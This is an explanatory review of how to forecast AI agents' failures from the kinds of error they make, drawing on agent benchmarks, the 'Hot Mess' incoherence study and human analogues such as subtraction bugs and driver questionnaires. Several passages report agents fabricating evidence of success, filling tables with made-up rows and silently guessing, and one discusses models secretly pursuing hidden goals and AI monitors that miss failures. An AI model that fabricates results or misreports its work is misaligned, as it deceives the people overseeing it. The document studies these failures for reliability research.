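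Other guesses produced no error message. In a harder version with six questions, the model sometimes guessed that the code for a region was "SW". The query ran but found nothing, and the model reported zero without checking which codes existed. In some spreadsheet tasks, it created its own database tables, filled them with made-up rows and calculated the answer from those. When the shop's guessing agent substitutes a plausible item for a missing one, the substitution can go unnoticed in the same way.

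So a guess does damage only if it is wrong and nothing catches it:

failures from guessing = guesses × share wrong × share not caught

Agent B guessed 21 times. Two thirds of its guesses were wrong and none of those were caught, which led to 14 failures. If the refund software rejected 80% of wrong orders and B then asked for the right number, guessing would cause about 3 failures, even though B guessed just as often. To forecast failures on a new job, the shop would need to know how often B guesses, how many of its guesses are wrong, and how many of the wrong ones are caught. The last two depend mostly on the job.

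Granite's habit was also easy to change. An instruction to start with the schema tool raised its success on the simpler task from 13 of 30 runs to 30 of 30. The 95% intervals, 27% to 61% and 89% to 100%, don't overlap, so the improvement was almost certainly real. But in this task Granite could look up the answer. The same instruction wouldn't help an agent whose customer never gave an order number, because its only good options are to abstain or ask.

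For questions that a model can't look up, the hallucination rate allows a simple forecast of how many false answers it will give. The rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and works out at about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. On a harder set of questions, where each model could answer only 40%, both would fail on 60 in every 100. Carbon should give false answers to about 7 of those 60, and Fable to about 41. Accuracy alone would predict the 60 failures, but not how many of them would be false answers.

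This assumes that the rates stay the same, and the evidence for that is mixed. Artificial Analysis reports that 86 models' net scores on its public questions correlated at 0.991 with their scores on its private ones. However, net scores combine knowledge with guessing, the models varied widely in ability, and both sets contained the same sort of question. Instructions can also change the rate, as when the note about scoring raised GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate from about 25% to 98%. A shop should therefore measure an agent's guessing under the instructions it will have in the new job.

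An agent that guesses when information is missing will, almost by definition, fail when information is missing. A more demanding test would measure how often agents guess when one item is missing, such as the order number, and use that rate to predict their failures when a different item is missing, such as the size of a replacement shirt. The agents should have equal accuracy on complete requests.

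Matsnev built tests that could be adapted for this. Half the tasks leave out something the agent needs, and the agent gives separate numbers for its confidence in its next action and its doubt about whether the request is complete. A single confidence figure mixes the two, so an agent unsure which of many similar shirts to buy can look the same as one that was never told the size. Agents built on five different models were better on average at recognizing incomplete requests when they gave separate numbers. The doubt about the request is the number to record for a forecast about missing information.

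## Errors that repeat, scatter or lead to further errors

An agent that guesses when a request is incomplete may pick the same wrong order on every attempt or a different one each time. An error profile records a guess in both cases, but the owner can predict which requests will go wrong, and how, if the error repeats. If it scatters, the owner can predict only roughly how many requests will fail, though running the agent again may help.

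### Ten runs of one request

Suppose a shop owes a customer a $48 refund and runs an agent ten times on a copy of the request. An agent whose errors repeat calculates $42 every time because it always leaves out the return postage, while one whose errors scatter calculates ten different amounts, one of which is $48.

The shop could let the agent retry if it can recognize a right answer, for example with accounting software that rejects a wrong total. Or it could take a vote by running the agent several times and using the most common answer. The table shows how often each approach would give the right amount if the ten runs reflect the agent's true chances and a random pick breaks ties. It also includes two more agents that get the amount right four times in ten.

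| Amounts in ten runs | One attempt | Up to three checked attempts | Vote of ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $42 every time | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten different amounts, one of them $48 | 10% | 27% | 10% |
| $48 four times, six different wrong amounts | 40% | 78% | 76% |
| $48 four times, $42 six times | 40% | 78% | 27% |

The two agents with 40% accuracy gain equally from retries, but voting nearly doubles one agent's accuracy and cuts the other's by a third. The first agent's wrong answers are too scattered to outvote the right one, while the second repeats the wrong answer $42 so often that it usually wins the vote.

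The repeating agent's errors are harder to catch because its ten matching answers look reassuring. If the shop withheld an answer whenever two attempts disagreed, as Kalai and colleagues did, it would stop most of the scattering agent's errors but none of the repeating agent's. The repeating agent is probably easier to repair, though, because one added line about postage might fix every run. Both remedies assume that the shop can safely try again. Repeating a calculation ten times takes little compute, but attempting to pay a refund ten times could pay the customer ten times.

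### Bias, variance and incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' errors scatter to learn whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving in ways that serve no goal. The title comes from a hypothesis by one of the researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently.

The study divides error into two parts:

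error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how far individual runs fall from that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = total variance / total error

The measure is 0 if the model does the same thing on every run, and 1 if the model's average is exactly right and all the error comes from runs that depart from that average.

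One version of the calculation uses the Brier score, extended to questions with several possible answers. Each run counts as 1 for the amount it chose and 0 for every other amount. For the agent with four right answers and six different wrong ones, the averages are 0.4 for $48 and 0.1 for each wrong amount. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.4)² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.42, and its variance is 1 − (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.78.

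| Amounts in ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $42 every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten different amounts, one of them $48 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $48 four times, six different wrong amounts | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| $48 four times, $42 six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The two agents with 40% accuracy have the same total error, 1.20, but different incoherence, so incoherence measures something that accuracy doesn't. Hägele and colleagues' main results use another measure of distance between probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they report similar patterns with the Brier score.

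They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which are now old, and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about safety-related behavior, and software repairs from SWE-bench. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of a program's tests each repair passed.

On a single pass-or-fail test, a model's incoherence equals its pass rate. If the model passes in a share p of its runs, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), and dividing variance by error gives p. A model that passes 90% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 0.9, and one that passes 10% of the time has an incoherence of 0.1. For this reason, comparisons of incoherence are most informative between runs with similar accuracy.

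When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took, incoherence rose with length in every setting. Questions that take longer reasoning are usually harder, so they also split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent than the shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This is good evidence that errors scatter more in longer runs even when difficulty is the same.

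Length may not cause the scatter. Raising the models' reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A run may instead grow long because the model has lost track of the task. In that case, an unusually long run is a warning sign, but a shorter time limit wouldn't help.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors became less incoherent, but on the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance, so their ability to identify the target improved sooner than their ability to reach it reliably.

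Averaging up to 32 runs of o4-mini on science questions reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs and left bias unchanged, as the theory predicts. For the agent with six different wrong amounts, averaging ten runs would cut the variance from 0.78 to 0.078 and leave the squared bias at 0.42.

If these patterns hold for current agents, then as an agent's work gets longer, a list of its usual wrong answers should become less useful and a second attempt more useful. But long jobs often change things in the world, and combining the results of several attempts doesn't undo damage such as a deleted database.

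### Whether scattered errors mean there is no goal

In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues wrote that failures on harder tasks become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". They expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with goals. The measure is a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores almost 1 even though it rarely errs. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0, the score for perfect coherence.

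In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, members of the research team accepted part of the criticism. One wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and they revised the blog post. But they defended the main inference, arguing that a model secretly pursuing its own goals would keep causing the same unwanted outcome, which the measure would count as bias.

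That defense works only if the measure records the outcome the model is working toward. Suppose an agent's training has left it aiming to close customers' requests as fast as possible. In ten runs of one refund request, it might pay too much, refuse to pay or send the customer to a form that doesn't work. One goal explains all these errors, but the runs would scatter widely if scored by the amount refunded. They would look consistent if scored by the time taken to close the request.

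Consistent errors are also weak evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. The agent that always forgets the postage has a large bias, but it may just have learned the wrong rule. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where they believe the training objective matched what people wanted. They write that bias could account for most of the error where training rewards the wrong thing, so their results can't show how common that kind of failure will be.

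The owner of a refund agent can leave the question about goals open and rerun a failed request to measure directly whether the agent gets it wrong again, and in the same way.

### Consistency in agents' runs

Rabanser and colleagues measured this for 15 models on two sets of agent tasks. One was GAIA, which has 165 research and reasoning tasks, and the other was a set of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times. If p is a task's success rate, Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of

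(2p − 1)²

This equals 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.

Imagine two agents that each succeed on 80% of a shop's 100 requests. One always fails the same 20, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 20% chance of failing each request, so its consistency is 0.36. When the same 100 requests come in again, the second agent will also fail about 20, but only about 4 of those will be requests it failed last time. A list of past failures therefore predicts the first agent's failures exactly but is useless for the second, because every request is equally risky for it.

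With five runs per task, agents look more consistent than they are, because a few runs can agree by chance. The inconsistent agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues found only modest outcome consistency in every model, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. As GAIA tasks got harder, consistency usually changed steadily, rising for some models and falling for others. An owner therefore can't predict from difficulty alone whether an agent's failures will repeat.

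They also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in different orders. The agents' use of computing resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA. So an agent can keep its working habits, as Badertdinov and Golubev found for coding agents, without reaching the same result each time.

None of these measures records the kind of error, so an agent that fails a request five times for five different reasons still has perfect outcome consistency on that request. Predicting how the next attempt will fail would require labeling the error in each rerun and counting how often the same label recurs.

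### Failed actions that stay in view

The member of the Hägele team who proposed the new name also pointed out that the team hadn't studied whether errors within a single run are correlated. They might be, partly because an agent's earlier steps stay in its context. When it tries something impossible, for example, the attempt and the error message can affect what it does next.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They measured the share of each run's text that consisted of failed actions and the resulting error messages. A small model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no such text and in 6.7% of runs where such text made up at least 40% of the total. This gap is weak evidence that the failed actions and error messages caused the failures, because harder tasks produce more of both failed actions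 and failed runs.

To separate the two, they took runs that were a quarter or halfway through and inserted one to three failed actions with error messages. These additions changed nothing in the simulated house and used up none of the remaining actions. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of the same length. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Turns inserted | Point in the run | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failed actions |
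| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A quarter | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Half | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | A quarter | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Half | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | A quarter | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Half | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

The failed actions reduced performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral turns did. But this extra loss didn't clearly grow with the number of failures, and about two thirds of the total loss from three failed actions came from the added length alone. The whole effect is also far smaller than the 33-point gap between clean and error-filled runs, much of which probably reflects the difficulty of the tasks.

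Deleting one failed action from a run's record raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The larger gain is hard to interpret because deletion also shortens the record, and because the runs with two failures to remove were a different group from the runs with one.

Unlike the inserted failures, real ones are often useful to the agent. In some runs, error messages led Granite to look up the right table names. An owner who deleted every failed action would also delete such hints.

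Wang and colleagues ran their controlled test only in ALFWorld and didn't compare kinds of error. Still, the mechanism suggests a testable prediction. A rejected action leaves text behind and a silently skipped step doesn't, so an agent whose errors are mostly rejected calls should get worse over a long run for a reason that doesn't apply to an agent that mostly omits steps.

### From the first error to the failure

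An error can also lead to others because the agent builds on it. *Failure as a Process*, the study of command-line tasks, traced this through its failed runs. Annotators marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without any message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had committed to building a website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder contained no project.

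This run was slower than most to show a problem, but the order of events was typical. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. According to *Failure as a Process*, the median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point of no return and about 16 for the first visible sign of a problem. Within individual runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, though 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten.

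Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which included at least one error that the agent recovered from. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. Visible warnings appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one warning before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. This fits the earlier evidence that agents often don't use visible signs of an error. Some of this difference is to be expected, because an agent has to change course to recover, and the annotators could see the whole run, including how it ended.

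One kind of error often followed from another. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, and 84% of those fabrications began at or after the point of no return. An error profile would be misleading if it counted each fabrication as a separate cause of failure. If fabrication were blocked, the agent would report these failures more honestly, but most of the tasks would still fail. Preventing the earlier errors would also remove many of the fabrications.

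The study also tested whether an AI monitor could detect, from only the beginning of a run, that the agent could no longer succeed. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it missed most failures. The share of failures it caught depended on the kind of decisive error and on whether it was given the task's requirements.

| Decisive error | Caught with the task's name only | Caught with its requirements |
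| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Lack of knowledge or ability | 12% | 30% |

The kind of error therefore matters when forecasting whether a run in progress will fail. A monitor without the requirements would miss nearly every failure of an agent that neglects them. Even when the monitor had the requirements, it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return, so it mostly confirmed failures instead of predicting them.

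### Failed checks that come together

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether failures within a run occur together. It tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supplied outdated or contradictory information. Each task had several checks, such as whether the agent corrected a file and whether it released a shared lock. The agent passed only if it met every required check.

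Their measure, co-failure lift, is the chance that a second check fails once one has failed, divided by the chance expected if checks failed independently. A lift of 1 means no clustering. Over the whole benchmark, lift ranged from 1.05 to 1.49. When failures cluster, more runs have none, so models passed more tasks than they would have if failures were independent. Claude Opus 5 passed 63.0% of checks. With independent failures, it would have passed 10.8% of tasks, but it passed 25.2%.

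Some of that clustering arises because hard tasks have more failed checks. When Lai and colleagues compared tasks of similar difficulty, 11 of the 15 models still showed clear clustering on easy tasks. On hard tasks, lift was between 0.99 and 1.06, which means almost no clustering. But lift has less room to rise on hard tasks. If 80% of checks fail, it can't exceed 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

They interpret the results on easy tasks as a chain reaction from an early mistake. That is plausible, but the failures could also share a cause. An agent that misreads a dashboard may edit the wrong file and send the wrong message without either error causing the other.

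Accuracy alone doesn't show how strongly one failed check predicts others. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed almost the same share of checks (63.0% and 62.2%) and of tasks (25.2% and 24.5%). On easy tasks, though, Opus 5 had a lift of 2.10 and Sol had 1.09, which wasn't clearly different from 1. A supervisor who finds one failed check in an easy task therefore has more reason to doubt the rest of the work if Opus 5 did it than if Sol did.

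### Success over many steps

Suppose each step of a job goes wrong with probability e, errors are independent, and any error ruins the job. The agent then succeeds on n steps with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With a 2% error rate, that is 82% for ten steps and only 13% for 100. If the agent recovers from a share r of its errors in time, only the remaining errors count:

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

Recovering from 80% of errors lowers the effective error rate from 2% to 0.4% and raises success over 100 steps to 67%.

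Recovery may be less complete than that if failed attempts make later errors more likely. The fourth column below assumes that each error the agent recovers from adds one percentage point to its error rate for the rest of the run. The last column again assumes no recovery, but errors are concentrated in some runs. The error rate is 0.5% per step in four fifths of runs and 8% in the rest, which keeps the average at 2%. All these rates are invented.

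| Steps | Independent, no recovery | 80% recovery | 80% recovery, but errors add up | Clustered, no recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 82% | 96% | 96% | 85% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% | 78% | 63% |
| 100 | 13% | 67% | 55% | 48% |

The clustered and independent agents perform similarly on ten-step jobs, but on 100-step jobs one succeeds more than three times as often as the other. Accuracy on short jobs is therefore a poor predictor of success on long ones. A forecaster also needs to know how errors are distributed across runs, which requires reading the successful runs as well as the failed ones.

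When errors cluster, an early error is also a useful warning. The chance that a run is one of the bad ones is 20% before it starts and 74% if the agent makes an error in the first ten steps. After such an error, a person might reasonably restart the job instead of fixing the error and continuing. Restarting has no such advantage when errors are independent.

Agents with equal accuracy can also differ in how often they recover from errors, and the difference matters more on longer jobs. Suppose one agent makes errors on 0.4% of steps and never recovers, while another makes them on 2% and recovers from 80%, so both leave errors uncorrected on 0.4% of steps. In a setting where neither can recover, the first completes 96% of ten-step jobs and the second 82%. On 50-step jobs, the figures are 82% and 36%.

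All of these formulas treat errors as chance events, which suits an agent whose errors scatter. An agent whose errors repeat might also have an average error rate of 2%, but get every step involving one particular form wrong and every other step right. It would complete every job without that form, however long, and fail every job with it, so a forecast that it has a 13% chance of completing a 100-step job would be wrong in both cases.

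## What kinds of error forecast in people

An agent that fails every job involving one particular form is much like a schoolchild who subtracts by a faulty rule. A teacher who knows the rule can easily predict the child's wrong answers. Researchers have studied tens of thousands of drivers, but have found it much harder to predict accidents from a driver's usual mistakes.

### A faulty rule for subtraction

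A pupil takes a ten-question subtraction test and scores 60%. The answers include 58 − 23 = 35, which is right, and 143 − 28 = 125, which should be 115. In every column, the pupil has subtracted the smaller digit from the larger, whichever was on top. In the units column of 143 − 28, the pupil calculated 8 − 3 instead of borrowing a ten to calculate 13 − 8.

If this rule accounts for all four wrong answers, the teacher can predict the pupil's answer to 52 − 17. The pupil will calculate 7 − 2 = 5 in the units and 5 − 1 = 4 in the tens, and write 45 instead of 35. From the score of 60% alone, the teacher could estimate only that the pupil has a 40% chance of getting the question wrong. The score is also a poor predictor of results on a different test, because this pupil will score 100% if no question needs borrowing and 0% if every question does.

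In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, who built a computer program called BUGGY to diagnose pupils' errors, called such faulty rules bugs. A bug is a small change to the correct procedure, such as a missing step. Brown and VanLehn explain in *Repair Theory* (1980) that saying a pupil has a certain bug means predicting both which questions the pupil will get wrong and the exact wrong answers. The table shows the predictions for three bugs.

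| Question | Right answer | Takes smaller digit from larger | Skips over a zero when borrowing | Turns the zero into 9 and stops borrowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 365 − 142 | 223 | 223 | 223 | 223 |
| 315 − 117 | 198 | 202 | 198 | 198 |
| 305 − 117 | 188 | 212 | 98 | 288 |

The last two bugs produce different wrong answers to the same question. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, points out that a teacher who knows only that a pupil has trouble borrowing across zeros can predict that the pupil will get 305 − 117 wrong and 315 − 117 right. A teacher who knows the specific bug can also predict what the wrong answer will be, which helps the teacher see which step to correct.

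Brown and Burton tested their list of bugs on 1,325 pupils who had taken a 15-question test. According to Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, more than 20% of the answer sheets matched a single bug exactly, and another 20% matched one closely. Bugs could account for more than 40% of the errors. The analysis also identified 107 pupils who had missed all six questions that required borrowing from a zero, a pattern hidden by their overall score of 60%.

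Careless mistakes would rarely produce an exact match. If a careless wrong answer had a one-in-ten chance of agreeing with a bug, six in a row would agree once in a million tests. But the researchers matched bugs to answers the pupils had already given, and they could combine bugs when one didn't fit. In one of VanLehn's examples, skipping over zeros can't explain the last two answers, so he adds a second bug, which makes the pupil write 4 as the answer to 4 − 4. Researchers eventually found 76 subtraction bugs, which make 2,850 possible pairs, so a pair may fit a short test by luck. A better test is whether the diagnosis predicts the pupil's answers to new questions.

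### Bugs that come and go

Some diagnoses quickly fail that test. VanLehn (1987) reports in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* that bugs can appear, disappear or replace one another over short periods, often with no teaching in between and sometimes in the middle of a test.

His explanation starts with the textbooks, which introduced borrowing with two-column problems only. In 43 − 28, the column next to the units is also the leftmost column, so a pupil may learn to borrow only from a column that is both next to the units and leftmost. In 365 − 109 there is no such column, so the pupil gets stuck and has to improvise. Borrowing from the leftmost column gives 166, and borrowing from the column next to the units gives 256, the correct answer. Adding ten to the units without borrowing from any column gives 266.

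One pupil used all three improvisations on a single test, adding ten without borrowing it from another column on three questions, borrowing correctly on two, and borrowing from the leftmost column on seven more. A teacher who diagnosed a bug from the first three answers would have mispredicted the other nine.

The gap in the pupil's knowledge stayed the same throughout. Someone who knew about the gap could have predicted which questions would cause trouble and named three likely answers to each, but could not have predicted which one the pupil would write. Brown and VanLehn's theory also predicted patterns in how bugs would change, and VanLehn reports that he later found those patterns in pupils' work. This is better evidence of forecasting than a match to old test results, because the prediction came first.

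A broad diagnosis can therefore be more useful for forecasting than a detailed one. "Trouble borrowing across three columns" would have stayed true of this pupil for longer than any of the specific bugs did. Judges already disagree more about fine categories of agents' errors than about broad ones, and the subtraction results suggest that fine categories may also go out of date sooner.

### A mistake that disappears when the task changes

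Schoenfeld also describes algebra research in which the kind of error pointed to a change that would prevent it. College students had to write an equation for "There are six times as many students as professors at this university." The right answer, S = 6P, was given by 63% of them, and the success rate on three similar problems was about 30%. More than four fifths of the wrong answers reversed the symbols, as in 6S = P, although the students solved over 95% of a set of simpler algebra questions.

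The researchers, John Clement, Jack Lochhead and Elliot Soloway, concluded from interviews that many students treated the equation as a picture, with six students on one side and a professor on the other. They didn't think of it as a way to calculate one number from the other. If that is the cause, the mistake should become rare when the task forces people to calculate.

Seventeen professional engineers attempted two problems of this kind at the start of a programming course. Nine wrote a correct equation about sandwiches and hamburgers. The next day, without having discussed that problem, all 17 wrote a correct program that took the number of people drinking liquor at a party and output the number drinking beer. The group was small and the two questions were worded differently, but the improvement is unlikely to be luck, and the 53% success rate on the equation would not have predicted it.

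Most people who get such equations wrong reverse the symbols, so no one would have needed to study a particular engineer's mistakes to predict that error. But pupils have many different subtraction bugs. In one of VanLehn's samples, only six of the 375 pupils with bugs always borrowed from the leftmost column, so a teacher would have to look at a pupil's own answers to predict that error.

### Drivers' errors and violations

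James Reason and his colleagues developed the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ) in the late 1980s, applying his distinction between errors and violations to motorists. It asks drivers how often they do various things wrong, usually on a six-point scale from "never" to "nearly all the time". Rowe, Roman and colleagues (2014) used a 27-item version in *Measuring errors and violations on the road*. The violations include ignoring the speed limit on a residential road and racing away from traffic lights. The errors include missing a give-way sign and failing to notice people crossing a side street. Slips such as getting into the wrong lane at a junction sometimes have their own subscale and sometimes count as errors.

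De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015), in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, pooled the studies that compared these answers with accidents. The table gives the correlations.

| Compared with | Violations | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents drivers reported, all studies pooled | .13 | .09 |
| Accidents 975 new drivers reported, average of four surveys | .14 | .11 |
| The same 975 drivers, with the four surveys combined | .24 | .19 |
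| Accidents in official or company records | .04 | −.03 |
| Measured driving speed | .24 | −.08 |

The pooled correlations with reported accidents cover 57,480 drivers for violations and 66,028 for errors, so chance can't explain them. They are small but can still matter in practice. About 13% of the new drivers in Rowe and colleagues' sample reported a crash in their first six months. If half of such a group were frequent violators, a correlation of .13 would mean that about 17% of the frequent violators crashed, compared with 9% of the others. An insurer could use that difference, but anyone who predicted a crash for every frequent violator would be wrong about 83% of the time.

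The speed results are the best evidence that the kind of mistake matters. Drivers who report more violations have higher measured speeds, while those who report more errors have slightly lower ones, if anything. Combining violations and errors into a single score for bad driving would hide this difference.

Violations and errors overlap as predictors of accidents because people who report more of one tend to report more of the other, with a correlation of .52 among the 975 new drivers. De Winter and colleagues predicted accidents from both scores, along with age, gender and mileage. On a common scale, violations had a weight of .20 and errors .08. When they used drivers' ranks instead of raw figures, the weight for errors fell to .03, indistinguishable from zero. Rowe and colleagues separated the general tendency shared by all the items from what was specific to each kind. The general tendency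 and ordinary violations each helped to predict crashes independently.

So the kind of mistake adds some information beyond a general count of mistakes. But the forecast didn't include drivers' earlier accidents, which are the closest equivalent to an agent's failure rate. The pooled studies also asked about mistakes and accidents at the same time, so they show that the two are correlated but not that mistakes predict later accidents. One item, which asks how often the driver has hit something unseen while reversing, counts an accident as a mistake. Removing it only lowered the combined correlation for errors from .19 to .18.

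### Why rare accidents keep correlations low

De Winter and colleagues argue that no questionnaire could correlate strongly with accidents, because most drivers have none in a typical study period. Even a forecaster who knew every driver's true risk would face this limit.

Suppose a forecaster knows exactly which of 200 drivers have a 5% chance of an accident each year and which have a 15% chance, with 100 drivers in each group. In one year, the safer group will have about 5 accidents and the riskier group about 15, so about 85 of the riskier drivers will have none. The correlation between risk and accidents is only .17. Over ten years at the same risks, it rises to .47, although the forecaster knows no more about each driver's risk than before.

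For a more realistic range of drivers, de Winter and colleagues simulated five million people whose risks followed an exponential distribution, in which most people have a low risk and a few have a very high one. If drivers average m accidents in the study period, chance adds m to the variance in their accident counts and real differences in risk add m². The highest possible correlation is the square root of the share that comes from real differences:

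r = √(m² / (m + m²)) = √(m / (m + 1))

Drivers report about 0.5 accidents each over three years, which limits the correlation between any predictor and accident counts to .58. Official records show about 0.16 accidents per driver, which lowers the limit to .37. Both limits are lower if drivers' risks are more alike.

This formula accounts well for the improvement when the four surveys were combined. The 975 drivers averaged 0.18 accidents per survey and 0.72 in total, which raises the ceiling from .39 to .65. If nothing else changed, the correlation for violations should rise from .14 to .23 and the one for errors from .11 to .18. The actual figures were .24 and .19. Combining surveys helps little when there is little relationship to begin with. In another study, of 382 drivers who answered five surveys, the correlation for violations rose from .09 to .19, but the one for errors rose only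 from .03 to .04.

The rarity of accidents only partly explains why the questionnaire predicts them poorly. The pooled correlation of .13 is far below the ceiling of .58. Dividing .13 by .58 to remove the effect of luck suggests that the violations score would correlate at only about .22 with drivers' true risk.

### Whether the correlation is real

In *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman (2015) think even a correlation of .13 between violations and accidents is too high. They reanalyzed the research with many unpublished results included and concluded that the true correlation is probably below .07.

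Their main reason is that the same people usually report both the mistakes and the accidents. A frank driver will admit to more speeding and more crashes than a driver who wants to look good, so the two answers can correlate even if speeding has no effect. Combining surveys can't remove this problem, because a frank driver will probably be frank in all four. Af Wåhlberg and colleagues found much larger correlations with self-reported accidents than with recorded ones. The correlations also shrank when they allowed for how much people drive, since high mileage gives more opportunities both to speed and to crash.

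De Winter and colleagues reply that recorded accidents are even rarer. By their formula, that alone should reduce a correlation of .13 to about .08. The average correlation they found with recorded accidents was .04, from seven samples totaling fewer than 1,800 drivers. A rough 95% interval runs from −.02 to .10, which is compatible with either side's figure and with no relationship. Mileage is a weaker objection to their own results, because violations still predicted reported accidents among the 975 new drivers with mileage held constant.

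The measured speeds show that the violations score reflects how people actually drive. The case for the errors score is weaker. Drivers often don't notice their own errors, so they can't report them accurately. New drivers' accident risk also falls sharply in their first few years as their skill improves, but their error scores hardly change. An error profile based on an agent's trajectories doesn't rely on the agent's own account, but it can have a similar problem if one AI judge both labels the errors and grades the results. A judge biased against an agent's style may label more errors and give lower grades.

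### Why subtraction is easier to forecast than crashes

A subtraction bug is a faulty rule that a pupil follows, so a teacher who identifies it can predict the pupil's answers. The next test contains more questions of almost exactly the same type. The rule produces a wrong answer every time it applies, and nobody corrects it. With half a dozen such questions, the teacher soon finds out whether the diagnosis was right.

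A driver's error score covers mistakes as different as missing a give-way sign and braking too hard on a slippery road, so two drivers with the same score may be at risk in quite different situations. Most of their mistakes cause no accident, because the road is empty or another driver brakes in time. Whether an error leads to an accident depends heavily on factors the questionnaire doesn't measure.

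Researchers could ask narrower questions, such as whether drivers who neglect their mirrors later hit cars while changing lanes. The mistake and the outcome would then be more closely related, as they are in subtraction, but the outcome would also be rarer. If those collisions were a tenth of all reported accidents, drivers would average 0.05 of them in three years, and the ceiling on the correlation would drop from .58 to .22.

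Categories such as "omission" are about as broad as the DBQ's scales, so an agent's error profile is more like a driver's score than a pupil's bug. But an agent's owner can collect failures much faster than a traffic researcher can collect accidents. If two agents fail 10% and 30% of the time, 100 runs of each will almost always show which is worse. The owner can also choose tasks that give each kind of error many chances to occur. The limit still applies to rare disasters. If agents delete a customer database once in 10,000 runs on average, and their risks vary as much as the simulated drivers' did, 1,000 runs of each agent would still leave a ceiling of .30.

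## Whether the kind of error predicts agents' failures better than accuracy

Agents fail often enough for researchers to test forecasts of their failures on tens of thousands of runs. Few of these forecasts use kinds of error, but the results provide baselines for judging those that do. For forecasts about particular tasks, task difficulty is a much harder baseline to improve on than accuracy.

### Two Django tasks

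Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues start with two bugs in Django, a toolkit for building websites. One agent attempted each bug ten times. It fixed django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once.

Suppose a predictor scores each run's risk using only the failure rate of its bug, which is 0.1 for the easy bug and 0.9 for the hard bug. The AUROC in the table compares each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes, giving one point when the failure has the higher risk score and half a point for a tie.

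| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard bug | Easy bug | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard bug | Hard bug | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy bug | Easy bug | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy bug | Hard bug | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

That totals 90 points out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.900. But all runs on the same bug have the same score, so the AUROC within each bug is 0.500. The predictor can therefore help decide which bug to give to a person, but it can't help decide which attempt at a bug to stop.

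The overall score is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

overall AUROC = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks

Here w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. It is 18% for the two bugs, but it shrinks quickly as a benchmark adds tasks. In the main sets of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was at most about 0.07%. An overall AUROC from a large benchmark therefore measures almost entirely how well the predictor can tell hard tasks from easy ones.

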